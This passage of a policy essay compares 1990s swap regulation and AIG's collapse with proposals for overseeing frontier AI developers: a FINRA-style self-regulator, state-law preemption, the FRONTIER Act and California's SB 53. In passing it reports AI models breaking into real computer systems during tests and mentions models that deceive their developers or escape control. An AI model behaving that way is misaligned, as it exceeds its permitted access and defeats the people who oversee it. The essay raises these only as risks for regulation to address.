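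The comparison with the rating agencies is a good warning about industry funding, but it fits FINRA only loosely, because a broker that dislikes FINRA's examiners can't hire different ones. The agencies' problem is more likely to recur where a developer picks its own auditor, which could easily happen under the White House accord.

FINRA also has more than 3,000 members, so it can usually offend one without risking much of its budget. If a dozen AI developers shared the cost of a regulator equally, each would supply about 8% of the regulator's budget. If membership were voluntary, a developer could withdraw that money whenever the regulator delayed its model. Compulsory fees would remove that threat. Nguyen and colleagues want to go further and bar industry funding for whoever defines "safe", while letting companies pay for shared testing equipment.

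They also worry about "composition drift" on FINRA's board. Public members outnumber industry members but can acquire conflicts of interest, which rules about who can join the board can't fully prevent.

Measurement may be the hardest of the five. FINRA can check whether a broker lied to a customer or kept proper records, because people broadly agree on what honest dealing looks like. Nobody can yet say with similar confidence which test results would show that an AI model is safe to release. A government agency would have the same difficulty, though, so the difficulty is no reason to prefer an agency to a self-regulator.

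### How much power can a private body have?

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, accepts much of the case for using private experts. He agrees that the government has less expertise than the developers and moves slowly, and that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than an American agency. But he calls the argument incomplete because self-regulation has repeatedly failed and faces constitutional barriers, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

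The Cato essay explains the main barrier, which is that Congress generally cannot give a private body the power to coerce people unless public officials keep the final authority. Officials need more of that authority as the private body's power grows. A federal appeals court applied this limit to FINRA in 2024, finding that it probably could not expel a firm called Alpine Securities through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. The ruling was preliminary, but a body that could keep an AI model off the American market would hold at least as much power over a company.

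Reviews and appeals make a self-regulator more accountable, but they also make it slower, and speed was one of the reasons for having it. Mark Thomas would let routine updates to tests take effect immediately, as FINRA's minor rule changes do, and give a new federal agency the final say on rules and penalties. That would keep most of the work quick, but it leaves open the hardest case, which is what happens to a model while its developer appeals against a ban. If the model stays off the market, the developer may lose its lead over rivals even if it wins the appeal, and if the model goes on sale, the public bears the risk in the meantime. The Cato essay sensibly recommends that Congress settle this in advance and set deadlines for the reviews.

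The essay also proposes splitting the job among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject. For example, a body for hacking might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the health department. Only the government could punish a developer or block a release. This arrangement is safer constitutionally, but competing evaluators could bring back the rating agencies' problem. The essay acknowledges this danger and proposes a federal minimum standard to address it. It is unclear which existing agency would supervise tests for models that deceive their developers or escape their control.

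### A supplement or a substitute?

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official writing for the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute, draws on financial history to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in governing AI but cannot replace public oversight (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, 2026). He also fears a system that favours a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

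FINRA's history supports his main point. Congress passed laws against securities fraud and created the SEC before it authorised the NASD, and FINRA still enforces those laws along with its own rules. An AI body set up today would have no comparable federal law behind it. The worry about established companies is weaker at the frontier. Mark Thomas points out that a model there already costs billions of dollars to build, so the cost of following rules would hardly keep anyone out. The worry would grow if the thresholds gradually fell to cover smaller developers.

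Others distrust the government more than the industry. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. This distrust is reasonable, since a president could use control over releases to reward friendly companies. But it concerns who should supervise a self-regulator, and gives little reason to leave one unsupervised.

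At the other extreme, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, as they do for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. This system would depend less on the industry's goodwill, but the agencies would need expertise that Frazier thinks they lack.

### What would separate it from the 1990s

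| Arrangement | Must companies take part? | Who supervises it? | What can it do to a company that breaks the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISDA in the 1990s | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| FINRA | Yes | The SEC | Fine, suspend or expel it |
| Hassabis's framework | Not at first | The federal government | Eventually, keep its model off the US market |
| The three companies' own plan | Not stated | Nobody in government | Not stated |

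Based on what the three companies have disclosed, their plan resembles ISDA more than FINRA. It could still be useful, since common tests and honest incident reports would be valuable even without penalties. But the voluntary standards of the 1990s were useful too, and they failed because careless firms could ignore them.

Compulsory membership and a public supervisor would make the biggest difference. If membership is compulsory, careless firms have to join, and careful developers don't lose customers to rivals that skip the tests. The supervisor is needed in case the self-regulator is lenient with its own members, as the NASD was. The supervisor needs enough staff to notice such leniency, and the power to overrule the self-regulator and act against developers directly.

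Both features would probably need an act of Congress, and the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis suggested might need one too. Rivals who agree among themselves to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, which restricts such agreements because they can harm customers, as the Nasdaq dealers' prices illustrate. FINRA can set common standards because Congress provided for it.

The last feature is the right to inspect a company before its product is ready for sale. Hassabis's review would begin at most 30 days before release. Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests, and a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. A regulator that started its review only in the final month could miss the most dangerous period, much as regulators reached AIG after it had sold the swaps.

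## Who had authority over derivatives, and who has it over frontier AI?

Opponents of Born's 1998 inquiry argued, with some basis in law, that it endangered existing swaps. If the CFTC even asked whether it should regulate swaps, they said, a court might decide that swaps were futures and therefore void.

### How a question could threaten a contract

The CFTC had authority over futures and commodity options, so a CFTC rule on swaps would imply that at least some swaps were one or the other. A future traded off an exchange was illegal unless it qualified for an exemption, and the 1993 exemption did not cover standardised swaps. In its release, the CFTC said that some swaps were becoming standardised. A bank losing money on such a swap could then argue in court that the government's expert agency had hinted that the contract was illegal.

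The President's Working Group on Financial Markets later reported that some traders had read the release this way. The questions about clearing and electronic trading also worried them, because the CFTC seemed to assume it could regulate both.

Born answered that the release expressly left every contract's legal status unchanged. She also argued, more persuasively, that the legal doubt already existed. Under the 1992 law, a swap that met the terms of a CFTC exemption was also protected from state gambling laws. A swap that no longer met those terms lost both the exemption and the protection from state law, even if no official raised the issue. The CFTC could have fixed that by widening the exemption, and it asked in the release whether it should.

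The other agencies also had something to gain. The House bill that Born opposed, H.R. 4062, would have created a new group of eight officials to review the rules for derivatives, with only one seat for the CFTC. According to Born, the agencies that would fill six of the seats had already testified in favor of taking away the CFTC's authority over swaps and dividing it among themselves. Born was also defending her own agency's authority. The legal argument has to be judged on its merits, and it was quite strong for one kind of swap.

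### Swaps on shares and bonds

In 1974 Congress gave the CFTC sole authority over futures, including futures on financial instruments, but said it was not otherwise reducing the SEC's powers. The two agencies soon disagreed over new products that had features of both futures and securities. Their chairmen, John Shad of the SEC and Philip Johnson of the CFTC, negotiated a settlement, which Congress wrote into law in 1982 and 1983.

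The Shad-Johnson Accord gave the SEC authority over options on shares and bonds, and the CFTC authority over futures on broad share indexes. It banned futures on a single company's shares or bonds.

Suppose a pension fund agrees to pay a dealer 6% on $10 million for a year, and the dealer agrees to pay the fund the return on $10 million of one company's shares. If the shares rise 20%, the dealer owes $2 million and the fund owes $600,000, so the dealer pays the fund the difference of $1.4 million. But if a court ruled that this swap was a future on a single company's shares, the dealer could try to keep that money.

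The CFTC's exemption protected interest-rate swaps even if they counted as futures. But the 1992 law barred the CFTC from exempting anything from the accord, so dealers in swaps on shares and corporate bonds had to rely on the CFTC's 1989 policy statement, which did not bind the courts.

These dealers were already nervous when Born's release came out. In February 1998 the CFTC had warned the SEC in a letter that a plan for lighter regulation of derivatives dealers might conflict with the Commodity Exchange Act, since some of the contracts could fall under that law. According to the Working Group, the letter particularly alarmed people who traded swaps on shares, credit and the debt of developing countries.

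The argument was therefore strongest for the kind of contract that later ruined AIG. Only Congress could change the accord, so Born could not solve this problem however careful her questions were, and her opponents were right that these swaps needed a new law.

### Could Congress have had both?

Congress could have protected swap contracts in 2000 without freeing them from supervision. The 2000 Act stopped parties from escaping a losing swap on the ground that it failed to meet the terms of an exemption, and that was enough to protect the contracts. Congress could have added a duty to report swaps and kept unreported swaps enforceable, so that a dealer who failed to file a report would pay a fine and still owe its counterparty any money due under the swap.

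Banks were already subject to such a system. They reported their derivatives to their regulators every quarter and held capital against them, and neither requirement made their swaps less enforceable. Securities regulators and tax authorities also punish many paperwork failures without cancelling the underlying deal.

The October 1998 ban on new CFTC rules shows that the two questions could be separated. One part of the ban froze the legal status of existing swaps, and the Working Group wrote that this "reduced legal uncertainty". Congress could have made that part permanent and let the rest expire.

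The need for legal certainty was a good reason to pass a law in 2000, but it was no reason to leave out reporting. Even if reports to the CFTC would have revived the old suspicion that swaps were futures, Congress could have said in the same law that a duty to report did not determine a contract's legal status, or sent the reports to the Federal Reserve. In 2010 it required dealers to report their swaps and also protected the contracts from most legal challenges.

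### The state laws that Congress overrode

State laws had also cast doubt on whether swaps were legal. Many states had banned bucket shops, and New York made them a crime after the financial panic of 1907. These laws typically targeted bets on prices in which nobody meant to deliver anything and the loser paid the difference. An interest-rate swap also ends with one side paying the difference, so a state court could have treated it as an illegal bet.

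It made sense to override these laws, because a dealer in New York might have customers in 40 states, and a swap that was binding in one state and void in the next would be of little use. Under the 1992 law, a swap was protected from state gambling laws if it qualified for an exemption whose conditions the CFTC could tighten. The 2000 Act gave financial swaps the same protection permanently, as long as the parties were large or rich enough. The states kept their general laws against fraud, but no federal agency gained the power to require records or reserves.

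States might also have regulated derivatives through insurance law, which requires insurers to hold reserves and lets state officials inspect their books. New York's insurance department had largely given up this option with its 2000 advice on credit default swaps. In September 2008, a week after the AIG rescue, the state announced that it would start regulating some of these swaps as insurance. It suspended the plan two months later, when federal agencies began working on the problem.

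The 2010 law then barred states from regulating swaps as insurance. It overrode state law more broadly than the 2000 law had, but this time Congress replaced state law with federal rules.

### AIG's supervisor

AIG had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a Treasury agency that oversaw savings banks and their parent companies. The whole group came under the OTS when AIG opened a small savings bank around 2000. The OTS was one of four agencies outside the Working Group that reviewed its report in 1999 and supported its conclusions.

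The OTS therefore had authority over the parent company, though nobody had authority over the swaps themselves. It also told European regulators that it supervised the entire group, so AIG avoided being supervised by one of them. But AIG's insured savings bank was a tiny part of the group, and an OTS regional director later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the agency's powers over parent companies were meant to protect the insured bank, not to monitor the risks an uninsured subsidiary might pose to AIG.

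In March 2009 Scott Polakoff, the acting director of the OTS, told senators that with hindsight the agency should have acted sooner to stop AIG's subsidiary from selling credit default swaps. John Reich, who had run the agency until shortly before, told the Commission that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue" what AIG's liability on the swaps was. The Commission concluded that the OTS could not supervise a company as large and complex as AIG and had not understood that its job included the subsidiary. Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

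This complicates the case against the 2000 Act. The OTS had the right to examine AIG and didn't see the danger in time, so another law granting authority might have achieved little. But the OTS had to look for the swaps itself, and a rule requiring AIG to report each contract would have delivered that information to a regulator. The reports might still have gone to the wrong one, since the OTS knew a great deal about home loans and very little about derivatives.

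### The vote against a ban on state AI laws

Authority over frontier AI is also divided. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, while Congress has passed none. Since 2025, much of the debate in Washington has been about whether to stop states from regulating AI.

In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a large tax and budget bill. Such a bill needs only 50 votes in the Senate instead of the usual 60, but everything in it must directly affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money, as The Texas Tribune (2025) explained. At first a state that regulated AI would have lost access to a $42 billion broadband fund. Cruz later limited the penalty to a much smaller fund, and agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and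 artists' likenesses, according to Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025).

Shortly before that compromise, 17 Republican governors had urged the Senate to drop the ban altogether and let states remain "laboratories of democracy", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Senate Debates Whether to Adopt Revised State AI Regulation Ban* (2025). CFO Dive reported that Blackburn soon abandoned her own compromise, calling it "not acceptable" to the people who most needed protection. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

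Opposition to the ban was weaker than the vote count suggests. Cruz voted with the majority because the deal had collapsed, and he told Roll Call afterwards that he was not giving up. But the ban was hard to defend in any form, because it would have stopped the states from acting without giving the federal government any new duty to act in their place.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws instead. An executive order instructs federal officials and can't cancel a state law by itself. Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked for a proposal that Congress could pass to override state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

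A state law stays in force under this order unless a judge strikes it down, and the government needs a legal ground for each challenge. The order probably discouraged some legislators, but Illinois adopted a frontier AI law in 2026.

### Federal action without a federal law

The administration's approach to frontier models changed considerably in the summer of 2026. Around the beginning of June, Trump signed an order for federal agencies to review new frontier models that developers volunteered. Later that month, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models.

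The first of these measures depends on the developer's consent. The second was compulsory, but it relied on export controls, which Congress designed to keep sensitive technology away from foreigners. Export controls can quickly restrict a model that foreign hackers want to use, but they are poorly suited to making a developer test its model for deception, publish a safety plan or tell the government about a laboratory accident. The CFTC had a similar difficulty in the 1990s, when it had to deal with swaps under a law about futures.

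Swap dealers and AI developers both complained that powers borrowed in this way left them unsure of their legal position. But dealers most feared being unable to collect money they were owed, and an AI safety rule doesn't normally void existing contracts. The legal-certainty argument made for swaps therefore has little force against AI rules in general. It mostly supports writing down in advance who may restrict a model and on what evidence.

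### The bills of 2026

Several members of Congress tried to do that in 2026, and each of their proposals would also override some state law.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What it would require | When the override would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Senate version of the ban, 2025 | Most AI regulation, in states that wanted certain federal money | Nothing | After five years |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws specifically about developing AI models | Safety plans, incident reports, audits twice a year | After three years |
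| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | Similar duties that grow with the developer's size, plus emergency federal orders | No end date |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an extent not yet published | A duty to design against catastrophes, plus federal power to block a release | Not published |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first of the 2026 proposals on 4 June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft covered developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have to hire federally licensed auditors and report critical safety incidents within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day.

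The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and let state attorneys general help enforce the national version. It would simply override other state laws, such as a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. States could still regulate how people use AI, and people could still sue over defective products.

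The three-year limit would also apply to the main federal duties, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). This is sensible for a subject that changes so fast. At expiry, developers would lose their uniform standard and safety advocates would lose their federal rules, so both would have a reason to press Congress to act again. The drawback is that three years is barely enough time to hire experts, license auditors and learn whether the audits work.

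Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a revised version of the safety provisions, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) divides developers into three tiers:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to report critical safety incidents and publish an account of each new model's abilities and risks.
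- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit. It would have to report catastrophic risks from models that it uses only internally.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would also need a licensed verifier, with access to its unredacted records at any time.

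A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then restrict the model, even inside the company. A first order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would need new findings to renew it. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

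This would answer much of the complaint about ad hoc intervention. It would also become the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still use export controls for a different stated reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign army, and courts would have to decide the limits of that use.

The official summary says that the new regulator could raise the thresholds for coverage, but mentions no power to lower them. If a cheaper model turned out to be as dangerous as the covered ones, the regulator would apparently need Congress to act. Harkin objected to the exclusion of swaps in 2000 for the same reason.

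In the Senate, Cruz was working on a draft AI bill with John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on the draft. Under the draft, developers would owe a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

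A duty of care doesn't go out of date when a particular test does, but it is vague. A developer might not learn what it required until a court decided a case, possibly after a disaster. The negotiators had not agreed who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted government experts involved. In July a deal had stalled partly because Anthropic wanted public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to block models, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relayed a report by Punchbowl.

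### The case against fifty sets of rules

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the state laws reflected serious work but that the risks cross state lines. They have a good point, because a developer usually trains one model and offers it everywhere, and can't easily build a separate version for each state. If two states set conflicting tests, the developer may have to satisfy both or withdraw from one. If one big state sets a strict rule, it in effect legislates for people who have no vote there. A catastrophe in one state could also begin with a model that a laxer state failed to check.

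Repeated paperwork is also a real burden. Suppose, using invented figures, that an audit costs $2 million and ten states each demand their own. The developer spends $20 million, and the tenth audit probably finds very little that the first nine missed. The money matters less to a frontier developer than the time of the few engineers who can answer the auditors' questions.

But only three states have passed frontier safety laws so far, so fifty sets of rules is still a forecast. The three laws are similar enough that the House sponsors could propose to combine them into one national standard. States can also act when Congress is deadlocked, which is Brad Carson's main objection to overriding them. Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor under state laws into a ceiling.

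Opposition also comes from conservatives. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported a federal bill but told Roll Call that its "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets.

### Overriding with and without a replacement

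Congress has overridden state law on swaps both with and without imposing federal duties. In 2000 it exempted financial swaps from state gambling laws and put no federal duties in their place. In 2010 it barred the states from treating swaps as insurance, but also required dealers to register, report their trades and hold capital or collateral. The 2010 arrangement gave market participants the uniform law they had wanted in 1998, and swaps trading kept growing.

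A federal rule can still be worse than the state rules it replaces. In 2004 the OCC ruled that the national banks it supervises could ignore many state laws against abusive mortgages. Its own standards were weaker than the strictest state laws, and some of the worst lending in American history followed. The ruling explains only part of the damage, because much of that lending came from lenders it didn't cover. But it does show that Congress should compare a federal rule with the state rules it displaces, and check that the agency means to enforce it.

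The 2025 ban on state AI laws would have repeated the arrangement of 2000. The FRONTIER Act is much closer to that of 2010, but its override of state laws might remain in force after its duties on companies are gone. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the bill, points out that nothing in the text makes the override depend on those duties. Technology companies have often persuaded courts that a law forcing them to publish information violates their right to free speech. If a court struck down the bill's transparency duties on that ground, the ban on similar state laws would remain, with no end date. The essay says one added sentence would fix this, and it seems worth adding. The sponsors could also restore the three-year limit, so that the ban would eventually expire.

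Americans for Responsible Innovation complained of another gap in the FRONTIER Act, which gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The June draft had protected them. But the revised bill's override is narrower than the draft's, covering three subjects instead of everything about developing a model.

The agency that takes over from the states also needs the resources to do the work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, had an appropriation of $15 million, a little over 1% of FINRA's budget. The June draft would have raised that appropriation to $100 million a year. The OTS had legal authority over AIG for eight years, and giving a small office responsibility for a dozen of the richest companies in the world could easily recreate its position.

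### Delays in Europe

The European Union has settled who has authority over AI, and its disputes are now about when the rules take effect. Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, whose developers have had legal duties since August 2025, while national authorities supervise most other uses. The Commission's proposed delay would move the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It would not change the main duties of frontier developers. A postponement with a final date is much easier to undo than an exclusion like the one for derivatives in 2000, because the rules take effect unless legislators act again.

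### Where the American bills stand

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The Senate draft once looked more promising. Klobuchar said in July that she and Thune would move forward "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). In September, people following the talks called the draft the only bill with a chance before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it within a week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). No text appeared that week.

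The November elections have changed who will write the next version. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January, so Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee and Thune will no longer be majority leader. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, though they think a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Until one becomes law, most of the written rules for frontier developers are state rules, and the federal government relies on voluntary reviews and any powers it can find in other laws.

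## What could early oversight have required at modest cost?

Congress eventually regulated swaps in Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. It gave the SEC the swaps based on single shares or on one or a few borrowers, and the CFTC nearly all the rest. The Congressional Research Service lists five main requirements:

- Someone must report every swap to a central database, called a swap data repository.
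- Most standard swaps must go through a clearing house.
- Those swaps must also trade on an exchange or a similar electronic platform.
- Swaps that stay outside clearing need collateral, and the dealers need capital.
- Firms that trade swaps heavily must register.

Companies outside finance that use swaps to hedge a business risk, such as an airline hedging its fuel costs, do not have to clear the swaps or trade them on a platform. These companies had argued that finding cash for collateral would stop them from hedging.

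Regulators could have imposed only some of these rules in 1998. The record since 2010 helps show which ones, and it also shows that reporting, the cheapest rule, was surprisingly easy to get wrong.

### What clearing does

Suppose bank A owes bank B $100 million, B owes bank C $100 million, and C owes A $90 million. The debts total $290 million. No two banks owe each other money, so a netting contract between any pair doesn't help. If A fails, B may lose $100 million. If that ruins B, C loses its $100 million and still owes $90 million to A's administrators.

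Now suppose a clearing house takes the other side of all three debts. A owes $100 million and is owed $90 million, so it pays $10 million. B owes as much as it is owed, so it pays nothing. C is owed $100 million and owes $90 million, so it receives $10 million. A single payment of $10 million, from A to C through the clearing house, replaces debts of $290 million. If A fails before paying, the clearing house still pays C, using collateral that A handed over earlier.

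The clearing house has to value each contract every day to know how much collateral to ask for. That is easy for a common interest-rate swap and close to impossible for a one-off contract between two firms. In 1998 the CFTC expected clearing to suit mainly "plain vanilla" swaps with some standard terms and easily established prices. It also warned that a clearing house might need closer oversight than any single trader, because so much risk would collect there.

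If A's collateral falls short, the other members cover the rest from a shared default fund. In 2018 a single Norwegian electricity trader defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm, and the other members lost about €107 million.

### How much of the market clears

Clearing houses handled about 16% of interest-rate derivatives in 2007 and about 10% of credit derivatives in mid-2010. According to ISDA's *SwapsInfo First Half of 2026 and the Second Quarter of 2026 Review* (2026), they handled 87.9% of the interest-rate derivatives trading reported in the United States in the first half of 2026, measured by notional amount. The share was 80.2% for credit derivatives based on broad indexes and 63.7% for the credit derivatives that the SEC oversees.

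Standard contracts are cleared far more often than others, a difference the averages don't show. In the second quarter, 96.4% of overnight index swaps, the most common kind of interest-rate contract, were cleared. Outside the three main kinds of contract, the share was 16.3%. Among credit derivatives based on indexes, clearing houses handled 99.3% of trading in the main North American indexes but only 33.9% of the less standard contracts. AIG negotiated its swaps on CDOs one by one, so they would have been harder still to clear.

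Worldwide figures are less certain. ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026) puts the cleared share of outstanding interest-rate contracts at 78.8% at the end of 2025. This figure may count some trades twice, because one swap becomes two when a clearing house steps between two dealers. ISDA's minimum estimate, which allows for this, is 64.9%. For credit default swaps, the corresponding figures are 70.2% and 54.0%.

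All this requires a lot of collateral. At the end of 2025, the major clearing houses required $423.5 billion of initial margin on interest-rate and credit default swaps, and the leading dealers and funds had collected another $524.7 billion on uncleared contracts. Initial margin is extra collateral that protects against a default, and LTCM's swap counterparties generally lacked it. If we assume, purely for illustration, that raising this money costs firms one percentage point a year more than they earn on it, the total cost would be about $9.5 billion a year, part of which their customers would pay. Title VII as a whole was therefore not a modest-cost reform.

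### Reports that nobody could read

In March 2013, CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia said the data in the new swap reports were "not usable in [their] current form" (O'Malia 2013, *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*). His staff could not find the trades of the "London Whale", a JPMorgan trader whose bets on credit indexes had cost the bank about $6 billion the year before.

The CFTC told dealers what to report but not what format to use, so more than 70 dealers each used their own. The rules required over a thousand pieces of information about each swap, and dealers left many of them blank. Loading the files crashed the agency's computers.

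O'Malia criticized how the agency was carrying out the law, but the agency later accepted much of this criticism. It cut the number of fields in rules that took effect in 2022, though up to 128 remain. The CFTC and SEC's *Joint Request for Comment on Swap and Security-Based Swap Data Reporting* (2026) conceded that complexity may have made the data less accurate, and asked which fields the agencies could drop. ISDA and SIFMA (2026), the trade bodies for swap dealers and securities firms, replied in August that the two sides should review all the fields together. Their members would save money with a shorter list, but the regulators seem to agree with them on this point.

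A first version in 1998 could have been much smaller. ISDA counted 633,316 interest-rate and currency contracts outstanding at the end of 1996. At a thousand characters per contract, the list would have fitted on one compact disc. Six facts about each contract would have been enough to expose a position like AIG's: the two parties, what the contract was based on, its notional amount, its current value, and how much collateral a downgrade would trigger. The collateral figure mattered most but was also the one officials in 1998 were least likely to think of, which is a reason to let the agency change the form later.

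### March 2020 and Archegos

The first big test of the new system came in March 2020, when the pandemic caused large price swings. ISDA concluded the following year that markets had held up better than in 2008 partly because of clearing. No big dealer failed, and officials were not left guessing who owed what to whom. But clearing doesn't fully explain the better outcome, because banks also entered 2020 with much more capital than in 2008, and the shock did not begin with bad loans.

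Clearing also caused some of the strain. International regulators later found that clearing houses' demands for initial margin rose by roughly $300 billion that month. Firms sold even government bonds to raise cash, and the Federal Reserve had to buy huge amounts of bonds to steady the market. Clearing had reduced the risk that a counterparty wouldn't pay, but it had increased everyone's need for cash when cash was already hard to raise. AIG had faced a more severe form of the same problem.

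After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, one exchange more than doubled the collateral it required on European gas futures. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, found that some traders responded by moving to private contracts without daily collateral, which are less visible to regulators. The London nickel crisis in March 2022 would probably have used up the clearing house's whole default fund if the exchange had not cancelled trades.

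Clearing also tends towards monopoly, since debts cancel out best when they are all held at one clearing house. Clarus' *Rates derivatives CCP shares show mixed Q2 dynamics* (2026) reports that LCH, a London clearing house, handled 87.6% of the euro swaps cleared by it and its main rival in the second quarter of 2026. The CFTC tested 11 clearing houses in 2024 and found that they had enough money to withstand extreme price shocks. But if the test missed a risk and LCH failed, a government would have little choice but to rescue it.

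When Archegos, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, collapsed in March 2021, the relevant part of the system did not exist yet. The firm had used swaps to make enormous bets on a handful of shares. In these swaps, the bank buys the shares and passes the gains and losses on to its client, so the client's name doesn't appear among the shareholders. Each bank saw its own trades with Archegos but not the others', and Archegos misled them about the total. When the shares fell, Archegos could not meet the banks' demands for collateral. The banks lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse, and a jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024.

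Congress ordered the reporting of such swaps in 2010, but the SEC's reporting rules took effect in November 2021, more than seven months after Archegos collapsed. The case therefore shows how long a simple requirement can take to come into effect, but offers little evidence about whether reporting works. Even with reports, someone would have had to add up the positions.

### What the CFTC could have required in 1998

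| Rule | Possible in 1998? | Nearest match for frontier AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Yes, even as a one-page notice | Developers tell an agency who they are and which models they are building | Customers know who the swap dealers are, but a training run can be secret |
| Recordkeeping | Yes | Developers keep test results and logs of how they use models internally | Nobody has settled which records matter |
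| Reporting | Yes, in a short form | Reports of incidents and of risks from unreleased models | A swap has a price, but danger has no agreed unit |
| Kept authority | Yes, by leaving the 1993 exemption in place | An agency that can revise definitions and duties | AI changes faster, so the agency would have to act more often |
| Capital and collateral | In part | Insurance, or proof that a developer can pay for harm | The worst harms exceed any company's assets |
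| Compulsory clearing | No | Compulsory tests before release | A clearing house loses money if it misjudges a risk, and a tester usually doesn't |

The requirements in the first four rows would have cost little. The CFTC had offered to accept reports that dealers already filed with other agencies. It would have needed help from the SEC or Congress with swaps on securities, but that obstacle was legal, not technical.

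Regulators could have permitted clearing in 1998, as the London Clearing House was asking them to do, but they could not sensibly have required it. The service barely existed, and nobody could price the contracts reliably. The market took another decade to become standardized enough for compulsory clearing.

Tests of frontier models are at a similar stage. A regulator can require developers to run them and hand over the results, much as the CFTC could have asked for a list of swaps. Requiring a passing score before release is harder to defend while experts disagree about what the tests measure. But the decade in which the swap market was maturing ended in the 2008 financial crisis, so an agency that starts by collecting information should be able to bring in stronger rules before the evidence is complete.

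### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly a law about information. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A large developer must:

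- publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks and guards against them, and then follow it;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

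Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or punish safety staff who report a serious danger. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01%, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

The ban on misleading statements is stronger than its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith suggests. That exception might have covered Cassano's remark about not losing a dollar, but a developer whose internal tests contradict its public reassurances would have a hard time using it.

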